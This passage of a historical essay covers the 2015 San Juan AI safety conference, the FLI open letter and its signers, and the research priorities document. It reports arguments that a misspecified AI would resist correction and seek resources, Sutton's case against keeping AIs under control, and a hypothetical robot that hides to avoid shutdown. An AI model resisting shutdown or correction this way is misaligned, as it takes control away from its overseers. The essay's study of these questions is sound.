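The last session, on 5 January, covered law and ethics. The programme used self-driving cars to illustrate the problem of liability. If the cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their manufacturers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks for the lives saved. The session also covered criminal uses of AI and the regulation of military and financial systems, which overlapped heavily with the 2009 panel's shorter-term and legal topics. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist; Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics; and David Vladeck,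 a law professor.

### The case for worrying about control

Russell, an established AI researcher, made the fullest argument about control in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. AI researchers say they want to build intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and Russell asked what would happen if they succeeded. To show how odd it was to neglect the question, he imagined an alien civilisation emailing humanity that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receiving an out-of-office reply.

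His argument assumed only that a machine could make competent decisions and had a goal that differed from what people really want, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The machine did not have to become malevolent or command armies of robots. Whatever a system's main goal is, it is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, prevents anyone from changing the goal, and acquires money and computing power. A machine with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even though nobody had programmed it to value its own survival.

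A mistake in the goal can also be much worse than it looks. If the designer leaves out something people care about, the machine's best plan will often push it to an extreme, because the goal gives it no weight. Tallinn borrowed an example from Russell, in which a self-driving car programmed to go from A to B as quickly as possible arrives with its passengers covered in vomit and police helicopters in pursuit. Adding speed limits to the goal would not help much, because the car could still accelerate and brake violently.

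This argument is about how capable a machine is, so it applies equally whether the machine took a century to build or improved itself overnight. Russell quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, but most of his case does not depend on it.

"Few AI researchers believe superintelligence is imminent", Russell wrote, but he argued that breakthroughs are hard to predict and that a non-negligible chance in the medium term was enough reason to start work. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The example shows that an expert's dismissal can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens, and Russell could equally have found confident predictions of breakthroughs that never came.

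Russell also answered colleagues who thought that nobody could control research. He cited the biologists who had met at Asilomar in 1975 and restricted their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman had taken care to limit that comparison in 2009, but Russell used it as a precedent. He told colleagues who suspected a campaign against technology that safety should be as ordinary a part of AI as containment is of fusion research. But he concluded that his own profession might be "running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history".

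### Possible remedies

Russell proposed replacing the goal of building AI with that of building "provably beneficial" AI, and said he did not yet know how to do it. Sealing a system off would fail if anyone wanted to use it, since some information has to get out. Restricting it to answering questions might also fail, because a very capable question-answering system might need an internal agent to direct its computations. One superintelligent program could also verify that another was safe before anyone switched the second one on. This would be useful only if checking decisions of a certain quality is easier than making them, which Russell left as an open question. The 2009 panelists had wanted more research on verifying complex systems. In his slides, Russell raised the hardest version of that problem, which was whether anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a system that thinks further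 ahead than its makers and can rewrite itself.

Russell offered the most on value alignment, which means giving a machine goals that match human ones. Designers normally specify a reward, a numerical score that the system tries to maximise. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine instead watches someone behave and infers the reward that would explain the behaviour. In a cooperative version, the person and the machine are players in a game, and designers look for a reward under which the game's stable outcomes are the best ones for the person. The machine starts out uncertain about what people want and averse to risk, so it explores cautiously. Russell acknowledged that learning values this way is difficult because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values vary between cultures. But he thought the vast record of human behaviour gave machines plenty to learn from, and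 that even far less intelligent machines working among people would need the same methods.

In *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom said more about institutions. He was a philosopher and the director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and had published the book *Superintelligence* the year before. He wanted theoretical progress on control, more trust between AI developers and people working on safety, and a supply of safety experts whom companies could hire. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, though companies could still earn commercial rewards along the way.

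Tallinn criticised both communities he wanted to bring together. He told people working on existential risk, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, to write code and build formal models so that nobody would mistake their work for "post-modernist babbling". He asked AI researchers to stop using some poor arguments, such as the claim that the warnings must be wrong because doomsayers always have been. His counterexample was a report by Manhattan Project physicists on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They soberly investigated a possible catastrophe, and nobody would now call them cranks for it.

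### Disagreement about timing and control

Sutton, of the University of Alberta, was one of the most eminent AI researchers at the meeting and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and a 10 per cent chance that it would never happen. He called this an educated guess. He thought human-level AI would very probably arrive eventually, because the economic incentives to build it were too strong to resist. On how people would build it, he pointed to chess, Go, language processing and vision, where researchers had expected human ideas to matter most but large-scale computation or data had turned out to matter more.

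His date was close to the figures in Bostrom's slides, where the combined median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the respondents as participants at earlier meetings, members of the Greek AI association, and highly placed authors in the field, so the figures are not a poll of the conference.

Two participants gave much less hopeful answers to a different question. Robin Hanson, an economist on the economics panel, had for some years been informally asking AI researchers how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past two decades. AI Impacts lists two replies from 2015 by people who were in San Juan, though they may have given them elsewhere. Francesca Rossi, president of the field's main international conference, estimated 10 per cent for constraint reasoning, her own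 area, and thought progress was slowing. Margaret Boden, a member of the 2009 panel, estimated 5 per cent without naming a subfield. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take about 200 years by Rossi's estimate and 400 by Boden's. Progress need not be constant, and people often answer questions about past progress and future dates inconsistently, but the replies suggest that not everyone at the conference expected human-level AI soon.

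In his slides, Bostrom separated two quantities that people easily confuse in such estimates: the time until "takeoff", when machine intelligence starts to climb from roughly human level to far beyond it, and how long the climb takes. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, with months or years in between. He believed takeoff "might be rather fast". The chairs of the 2009 panel did not make this distinction in their report.

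Sutton disagreed sharply with Russell and Bostrom about what to do about powerful machines. He thought that humans would not control all AIs, and he objected to efforts to keep them under control. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for force. He argued that making superintelligent slaves would make superintelligent adversaries, and complained that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He wanted social, legal and political arrangements for sharing power with AIs, and told his audience to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

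Sutton's argument does not apply to a machine whose goals already match its owner's, because it would not be working against its will, and Russell was trying to build such machines. But the argument shows that someone can expect AI to escape human control without wanting research to prevent it. That expectation put Sutton further from the 2009 panel than many of the people who worried about AI. Tallinn's talk included a reply of sorts. He called the idea that a machine takeover might be a natural step in cosmic evolution "ersatz humility", and said he answered it by reminding parents that their children belong to humanity too.

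### The participants

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains biographies of 77 participants. The official group photograph names 79 people, seven of whom have no biography, including the writer Sam Harris. Five people have biographies but are missing from the photograph. Together, the two sources list 84 people, close to the figure of about 80 in the institute's *2015 a year in review*. Horvitz and Norvig appear in neither list, so they may have served on the committee without attending.

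In the table below, anyone among the 77 who had founded or worked for FLI, CSER, FHI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) counts under existential risk, whatever their other job. The table classifies everyone else by the main occupation in their biography, or by their affiliation in the programme if the biography is unclear. Students count as researchers. People at companies count as AI researchers only if they did or directed technical work.

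| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | 19 | Russell, Sutton, Rossi, Thomas Dietterich |
| Industrial AI researchers | 9 | Hassabis, Legg, Ilya Sutskever of Google |
| Founders and staff of existential-risk organisations | 18 | Bostrom, Tegmark, Yudkowsky |
| Scholars and writers in other fields | 16 | Brynjolfsson, Calo, Greene, Vinge |
| Business people and funders | 15 | Musk, Manyika, Kent Walker of Google |

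AI researchers were thus 28 of the 77, or slightly more than a third. Seven of the 28 are doubtful cases. The programme listed Joscha Bach under MIT, but he described himself as an entrepreneur in Berlin. Neil Jacobstein taught at Singularity University, which is not a conventional university. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, Owain Evans was a doctoral student in philosophy, and Bill Hibbard worked at a space science centre. Richard Mallah directed AI research at a company but also belonged to FLI, and Michele Reilly's firm sold machine learning to medical and life scientists.

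Four others might also count as AI researchers. Mustafa Suleyman and Scott Phoenix had each co-founded an AI company, although their biographies describe business careers. Vinge was a retired computer science professor better known for his fiction, and Alexander Wissner-Gross worked on applied computing at Harvard. Depending on how many of the eleven uncertain cases are included, there were between 21 and 32 AI researchers, a minority even at the highest count.

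The size of the existential-risk group depends more on the sorting rule. If people were sorted by their main job, Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna and the philosopher Huw Price would move to the scholars of other fields and Tallinn to the funders, leaving twelve. Benja Fallenstein's biography names no employer, but her research on friendly AI places her in this group. The scholars of other fields include Toby Ord, whose biography mentions only a project on population ethics; Geoff Anders, who ran his own institute; and Hanson, who was an associate of FHI but not on its staff.

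Eleven participants came from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. Five of them, counting Suleyman as a manager, were lawyers, managers or policy staff rather than researchers. No participant's biography lists Microsoft, Facebook or IBM as a current employer. The organisers had also invited critics of the 2009 panel. Hibbard, who had called the panel's reassurance a mistake, attended, as did Wendell Wallach, who had complained that nobody from machine ethics took part in 2009.

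### Recollections of the mood

The best-known account is by Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), written six months later, he called the atmosphere "electric". He had expected to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He thought people might later see the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment as a field, and recalled that a year earlier fewer than five people had worked on the subject full-time.

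Soares's surprise is informative because he had expected resistance and had good reason to notice it. However, the consensus he described is modest. Both Sutton and someone who worried only about jobs and lawsuits could agree that many challenges lay ahead. Soares also wrote the post just before a MIRI fundraiser, and in it he thanked donors for their part in the change.

Tegmark had aimed for this kind of agreement. In *Life 3.0*, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, he wrote that the goal was to shift the conversation "from worrying to working", and to stop people bickering about how worried to be. That was sensible for someone who wanted research to begin, but it makes the friendly atmosphere poor evidence that participants had come to agree on the size of the danger, since the host had tried to move them past that question. The open letter, which circulated at the conference according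 to the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), had the same practical emphasis. When Tallinn spoke on the second day, he thanked the many people in the audience who had already signed it.

### Musk's pledge and the grants competition

Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, to be distributed through FLI. According to Soares, Musk gave the money because he was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were turning to the problem. Tegmark had hoped for such funding from the start, and he remembered the announcement as the climax of the conference.

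Krakovna's *AI Risk Why and How* gives the results of the competition that followed. By March 2015 FLI had received about 300 applications for a total of $100 million, ten times Musk's gift. In July it funded 37 teams, about one applicant in eight. Thirty-two of the awards were for research projects, four for outreach and one for a new centre. MIRI reported that Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre to study the geopolitical problems of powerful AI, and that MIRI received $300,000 directly.

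Fallenstein's project was on aligning superintelligence with human interests, and Russell's was on value alignment. Other projects would be useful for ordinary software and fit what the 2009 panel had recommended. Alex Aiken proposed to verify mathematical properties of AI systems, Percy Liang to predict and detect their failures, and Dietterich to make them more robust by having them recognise and explain anomalies. Five of the seven project leaders Krakovna named had been in San Juan, but she chose them as examples, so the proportion may be different in the full list.

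Three hundred applications is a striking number for a field in which, by FLI's account, few people had previously thought about safety, and the interest extended well beyond the conference's 80 or so guests. But researchers also apply for grants when they merely find a topic respectable and close to their existing work, so the applications are better evidence that AI safety had become an acceptable research subject than that the applicants feared losing control of AI.

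## The open letter and who signed it

The open letter that circulated in San Juan has four paragraphs, mostly about the progress and benefits of AI. It avoids nearly every question the conference speakers disagreed on.

### The argument of the letter

The letter opens by saying that AI research had concentrated for about twenty years on intelligent agents, which are systems that perceive their environment and act in it. Intelligence here roughly means the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, so a machine can have it without consciousness or free will. The letter credits shared theory, data and processing power with successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering.

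The next argument was economic. Once a technique is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts investment and leads to more improvements. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom gave the example of Amazon's book recommendation algorithm, where a one per cent improvement has a lot of value. This commercial feedback loop requires only customers, unlike Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines that can design better machines.

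The drafters then claimed "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that its impact on society would probably grow. They cited no survey to support this. Horvitz and Selman had also described steady progress in 2009, but they used it to explain why AI researchers faced nothing as urgent as the molecular biologists had in 1975. The drafters gave it as a reason to start work. These positions are compatible because the work could be worth starting long before the problem became urgent.

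According to the letter, everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI to magnify it. The letter describes an end to disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". Its only direct reference to harm is in the next sentence, which says research should find out how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" but does not name any pitfalls.

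The letter's third paragraph recommends more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, summarized as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It describes this as a significant expansion of a field that had mostly studied techniques without regard to their purpose. The work would involve economists, lawyers and philosophers, as well as specialists in computer security and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as specified. The letter ends by claiming that such research is important and timely, and that researchers could begin on concrete problems at once.

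The requirement that systems do what people want is hard to object to, partly because it covers failures of very different sizes. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the example of a mortgage company's learning system that breaks the law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. A superintelligence that stops its makers from switching it off would fail the same requirement, and a signer could have had either case in mind.

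### What signers did not have to accept

The words "risk", "danger" and "safety" do not appear in the letter, and "control" appears only in the name of an engineering field, "control theory". Signers did not have to give a probability of catastrophe or a date for human-level AI, and the letter mentions neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion. It proposes no pause, regulation or limit on research. It calls for research that focuses "not only" on more capable AI but also on its benefit to society, so a signer could continue capability research unchanged. The attached research priorities document does discuss superintelligence, but the letter describes that document only as a source of examples.

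The drafters cited the 2009 panel as a forerunner, writing that it had been motivated by "such considerations", which referred to the progress of AI and its benefit to society. They did not mention that AAAI had also asked the panel to respond to fears about loss of control, or that the panel's conclusion was skeptical. A panelist who still agreed with all of the interim report could have signed the letter without contradiction.

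Later open letters asked for much more than the January 2015 letter did. In July 2015 more than 1,000 researchers in AI and robotics called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as The Conversation's *Open letter* reported. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Its 2025 statement, which the institute lists with 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Someone who wanted safer AI could reasonably refuse to sign any of these, but had much less reason to refuse the January 2015 letter.

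Some signers had already given a much stronger warning. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek had written in a newspaper article that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes the article and calls the open letter "rather modest" by comparison.

### The number of signatures

CSER counted over 70 signers on 11 January 2015, describing them as AI scientists and AI safety researchers, although it named Hawking and Musk among them. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds by the next day. The total was nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine's winter issue went to press. The Future of Life Institute's page now gives 11,251 at the top and "over 8,000" in the text, which is presumably out of date.

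The later totals provide very little information about AI researchers because anyone could sign, as The Independent pointed out in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*. AI Magazine's editor noted that the signers included many AAAI Fellows, but also filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. A journalist who covered the letter for io9 mentioned signing it too. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a team review them. These checks help confirm that a signature is real, but not that the signer knows anything about AI.

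### The early signatories

The 112 names that AI Magazine printed are more informative because most are listed with a job or an institution. The table below sorts them by the same rules as the conference participants. It classifies people with two employers by the first one printed, so Hinton, of the University of Toronto and Google, counts as an academic.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
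| Academic AI researchers | 36 | Russell, Rossi, Bengio, Walsh |
| AI researchers at companies and private institutes | 23 | LeCun, Norvig, Christopher Bishop of Microsoft |
| Founders and staff of existential-risk organisations | 22 | Bostrom, Tegmark, Yudkowsky |
| Scholars and writers in other fields | 17 | Hawking, Brynjolfsson, Vinge |
| Business people and funders | 14 | Musk, Steve Wozniak of Apple |

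AI researchers were thus 59 of the 112, or slightly more than half, compared with slightly more than a third of the conference participants. Six of the 59, such as Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University, were already doubtful cases in the conference count. Two more are doubtful because the magazine lists Grady Booch only as an IBM Fellow and Stephen Reed only with the name of a website. The four other conference participants who might have counted as AI researchers all signed, so the total could be anywhere from 51 to 63.

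The signers also held more senior positions in the field than the conference guests as a whole. They included AAAI's president and three of its former presidents, all of whom had served on the 2009 panel. Michael Wooldridge chaired the European coordinating committee for AI, Dan Roth edited one of the field's main journals, and Leslie Pack Kaelbling had founded another. The letter also attracted mainstream AI researchers who had not attended the San Juan conference. Five early signatories worked for Microsoft, IBM or Facebook, which no conference participant's biography listed as a current employer. Another fifteen worked for Google or DeepMind.

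Someone probably sorted at least the first half of the list of signatories, so a high place on it is not good evidence of eagerness to sign. AI Magazine's editor wrote that the names appear in the order of signing, but the first 35 are all AI researchers or founders of AI companies. A block of entrepreneurs and investors follows, and five MIRI staff appear in a row later in the list.

### What signers said about loss of control

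In remarks quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Russell warned of "species-ending problems" if machines with the wrong values became more capable than humans. He also wrote that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. His account is useful because researchers may hesitate to express such fears publicly, but he named none of these colleagues and was trying to persuade the profession at the time.

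Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, described the singularity as so distant that "we can write science fiction about it", and agreed with Bengio that there was "quite a bit of time". He still thought researchers should plan precautions and write guidelines, even for an AI uprising that was very unlikely and very far off, and took as his model the bioethics panels that met before genetic engineering was in wide use. He was also impatient with people who asked whether a superintelligent machine might reprogram itself to remove its safeguards. In a remark reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he said that most of them were not AI researchers or even computer scientists.

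Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), was more pessimistic in 2015 than his later reputation as a convert suggests. At a Royal Society meeting that year, he told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and counted himself in "the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When The New Yorker's reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, he said that was like asking whether a child can control its parents, and that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

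Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, another pioneer of deep learning, was more confident. A year after the letter, Knight (2016) asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* whether AI might start to improve itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that this is not how researchers build AI. He said machine learning systems did improve themselves, but very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses than about computers taking over the world, but he agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences.

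Bengio later recalled, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away" at the time. He had been glad that some people studied AI safety but "quite content" to continue with his own work. However, in a discussion of the 2016 interview *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a commenter who claimed to be a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory said they had spoken with him about AI safety several times and thought that Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng had all moved towards taking it seriously. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits with Bengio's account if he had come to approve of safety research without feeling any need to change his own.

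Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, and Toby Walsh, then president of the AI Access Foundation, both signed the letter. Their signatures are evidence that they supported the research, but do not indicate what they thought about control. Rossi's low estimate of progress in her own subfield suggests she did not expect superintelligence soon, but it does not establish whether she thought people could control one.

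A signature did not commit a company to anything either. Both founders of the AI company Vicarious were early signatories. In early 2015 a reporter asked the company how much time and money it spent guarding against superintelligence. His Popular Science article, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), concluded that it was doing nothing.

### The headlines

Galef listed thirteen outlets as a sample of those that covered the letter. One of the most dramatic headlines came from the technology site CNET: *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not "grow beyond humanity's control", but the letter contains no pledge and no plan to coordinate anything. He also referred to the time "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people,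 although the signers had not taken a position on whether that would happen.

Gizmodo's io9 story, *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, was more accurate than its title. It correctly reported that the signers did not want a ban, but it said they called for "responsible oversight", which is not in the letter either. The University of Washington press office's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) came closest to the letter's own wording.

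Popular Science criticised CNET and the BBC for publishing such stories without interviewing anyone who had helped to write the letter. It called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press while raising nearer-term concerns. Krakovna said the organisers wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. She was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

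Days later Musk announced his $10 million gift and said that civilisation might not recover from some possible outcomes. The magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. The dramatic headlines misdescribed the letter, but they were close to the fears of some prominent signers. Reporters knew what Musk and Hawking had said before and assumed that the other signers agreed with them.

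### Did skeptics and worried researchers really disagree?

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam asked on the blog Marginal Revolution what "actual AI researchers" thought of the risks, and quoted four skeptics: LeCun, Ng, Oren Etzioni and Michael Littman. The blogger Scott Alexander replied with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of eminent researchers who took an intelligence explosion or extreme risk seriously. He named Good, Alan Turing and ten contemporaries, including Russell, Sutton and Shane Legg.

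Alexander did not want readers to conclude that the field was split into two camps. He noticed that the skeptics kept saying that nobody was close to human-level AI or could see an obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed with both points, and said that the leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk did too. He pointed out that Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI expected human-level AI significantly later than the researchers whom Müller and Bostrom had surveyed. As he saw it, the skeptics and the worried researchers agreed that "a couple of bright people" should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic. They differed in which of these points they emphasized and in how soon they wanted to prepare.

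In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) welcomed this conclusion and summarized it as agreement that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good. Alexander had thanked people from MIRI and FLI for their help with the essay, so Krakovna's endorsement is not independent support.

The early signatories provide some evidence for his view. They include two of Naam's four skeptics (LeCun and Etzioni) and five of Alexander's ten contemporaries (Russell, Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan and Andrew Davison). These numbers are small and others may have signed later, but willingness to sign did not distinguish the worried researchers from the skeptics. LeCun's call for precautions also closely fits Alexander's description, as does Selman's remark that studying runaway AI was a job for "a few people".

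Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, fits it badly. Two weeks after the letter became public, he wrote that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humans is "purely science fiction", as Polhemus (2015) reported in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*. One of his reasons was that some problems associated with human intelligence are NP-complete. Every known method that always solves such problems exactly can become hopelessly slow as the problem grows, so a machine that doubled its computing power might gain very little. This is an objection to runaway intelligence at any date. Littman did want developers to take seriously the danger of automated traders crashing the economy or power grids overreacting to fluctuations, and he could have signed the letter for that reason alone.

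Alexander also understated a disagreement about how machines would become dangerous. LeCun insisted that intelligence and autonomy are different things, and Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, objected that the pessimists wrongly assumed a smart computer would create its own goals. Russell did not assume this in San Juan, because the machine he described resisted correction in pursuit of the goal its designers had given it. If LeCun was right, people could build machines far more intelligent than themselves and still use them as tools, so it would matter much less whether such machines arrived in 2030 or 2130. Alexander noticed the problem with Etzioni's objection but treated it as a sign that some experts had not read Bostrom, rather than as part of a real difference of opinion that more time would not necessarily resolve.

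Two of the signers, Etzioni and Russell, were soon arguing in public. In 2016 Etzioni wrote an article claiming that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe responded in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

### LeCun, Hinton and Bengio since 2015

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, are the eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth names on the list. In 2015 they all expected human-level AI to be a long way off. If worried researchers and skeptics had disagreed only about timing, faster progress should have moved all three in the same direction.

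Bengio and Hinton both changed their views. Bengio wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to change his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. In February 2026 he recalled realising in 2023 that the field was on a course that could be "very dangerous for humanity", and changing the direction of his work as a result, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). Hinton told Zhao (2025) in December 2025 that he had timed his departure from Google so that he could warn about superintelligent AI taking control. Once AI is smarter than people, he said, it may not need them and "may just take over". In The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". But his doubts about control go back at least to 2015, so the biggest change was probably in how soon he expected the problem to arise.

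LeCun saw the same progress and was not persuaded. In TIME's 2023 profile *Yann LeCun*, he dismissed existential fears about AI as "preposterous" and compared them to an "apocalyptic cult". His reasons were partly about timing, since he expected large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to reach a dead end soon. His language was much harsher than in 2015, when he had wanted precautions even against a very unlikely uprising.

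None of the three would have to withdraw his signature from the 2015 letter. LeCun and Bengio can both still want AI systems to do what people want. Bengio signed the 2023 call for a pause and then, after reading more about AI safety, concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. The letter was broad enough for both men to sign, so nobody could have told from the signatures who would later fear losing control of AI.

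## The research priorities document beside the 2009 recommendations

Signers of the open letter agreed that AI systems should do what people want. The longer document that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter gives reasons to fear that the systems might not, and describes research that might help. Comparing it with the 2009 panel's interim report shows which advice changed in six years.

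### The drafters and their revisions

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the first draft, with major input from János Kramár and Richard Mallah. Of the three authors, only Russell was a mainstream AI researcher. Tegmark was a physicist and FLI's president. Dewey had worked at Google and Intel, but by then held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

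The research priorities document thanks 18 people by name for their feedback. Four of them had served on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Selman, Tom Dietterich and David Parkes. Bill Hibbard, who had attacked the panel for reassuring the public, also commented, as did Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. Their feedback doesn't show that they approved of the result, and nobody has published the comments, but Horvitz and Selman had a chance to object to how the drafters used their report.

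The research priorities document changed after people had begun to sign the letter. The Future of Life Institute last updated its January version on the 23rd, twelve days after the letter became public, so the earliest signers may have read something slightly different. AI Magazine printed a further revision that winter. Most of the changes were small, but the revision added a reply to unnamed critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI". The reply rejected the label and said that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that their field's impact is beneficial.

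FLI also produced a longer companion for grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which was much franker about superintelligence. The survey described people building one as "a very real possibility". It compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which will survive only as long as people value them more than whatever people could gain by eliminating them. The survey shares many paragraphs with the research priorities document, so the milder tone of the research priorities document was probably deliberate.

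### Four ways for a system to go wrong

Russell and colleagues divided the research by how capable the systems would be and gave no dates. The short-term part covers AI that already existed or nearly did, while the long-term part covers systems that can learn "with human-like breadth" and outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its short-term section with economics. The questions there include which jobs machines would take over and in what order, whether policies such as a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, would help, and what allows people to flourish without jobs. Ancient aristocrats and many citizens of modern Qatar are given as examples of groups that have not needed to work. The questions on law and ethics include who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, how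 the car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

The rest of the short-term part is computer science. The authors sorted it under four headings, which they used again for the long term.

| Heading | The designer's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code researchers checked mathematically against a specification |
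| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that does exactly what its designer asked and leaves the floor dirty |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Software that detects intruders or finds exploitable flaws in other programs |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | A self-driving car that can hand over safely to a human driver |

Verification produces theorems of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ." The system can still be bad when the theorem is correct, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirements.

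The robot vacuum cleaner comes from the textbook by Russell and Norvig. Its designer tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its container. The details that follow are invented so that the same robot can serve as an example under all four headings.

Suppose a cleaning robot's engineers assume a flat floor and a charged battery (φ), and require the robot to collect as much dirt as the battery allows (ψ). If they prove that its program meets the requirement under those assumptions, they have verified the program.

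The robot then picks up 50 grams of dirt, tips it back onto the carpet and picks it up again. After ten rounds it has collected 500 grams, and the floor is no cleaner than after the first. The proof still holds, because the robot is collecting as much dirt as it can. The failure is one of validity, and the textbook's remedy is to make a clean floor the goal instead of collected dirt. That may not be enough either, because a robot designed only to keep the floor clean might throw away a lost earring. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can verify the requirement itself in the same way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

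Security fails if someone breaks into the home network and gives the robot a new goal. The engineers' proof does not cover this because they assumed that nobody would alter the program.

Control matters once the owner notices the problem and wants to stop the robot and correct its goal. The owner of an ordinary vacuum cleaner can stop it by pressing a button. The short-term control problems in the document are harder but still familiar, such as when an automated car should return control to its driver and which decisions in a team of people and machines most need human judgment. A much more capable robot might have a reason to prevent its owner from pressing the button.

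### Why a machine might resist shutdown

The document gives a shorter version of Russell's San Juan argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. He and his co-authors called this "a natural subgoal" and cited earlier work by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

Suppose the same robot expects to collect another 400 grams of dirt if it runs until evening and none if its owner switches it off, and it puts the chance of being switched off at 50 per cent. Its expected total is 200 grams. Hiding under the sofa would cut the chance of being switched off to 10 per cent but waste enough time to lose 20 grams of dirt, so the expected total would be 90 per cent of 380 grams, or 342 grams. A robot that compares actions only by the dirt it expects to collect will therefore hide, even if nobody designed it to fear death.

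The calculation holds only if the robot understands that its owner can switch it off, can act to prevent that, and has a goal that gives no weight to what the owner wants. Real vacuum cleaners do not meet the first two conditions, which is why the problem belongs in the long-term part. Designers choose the third, perhaps without noticing, so they may be able to choose differently.

Russell and colleagues called a system *corrigible* if it does not try to avoid correction, and they thought research on such systems looked "tractable and useful". One approach is to change the system's utility function, the numerical measure by which it ranks outcomes. If the robot, when switched off, received credit for the 400 grams it would have collected, it would gain nothing by hiding. But the designer would have to get the credit right, because with 500 grams of credit the robot would have a reason to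 provoke its owner into switching it off.

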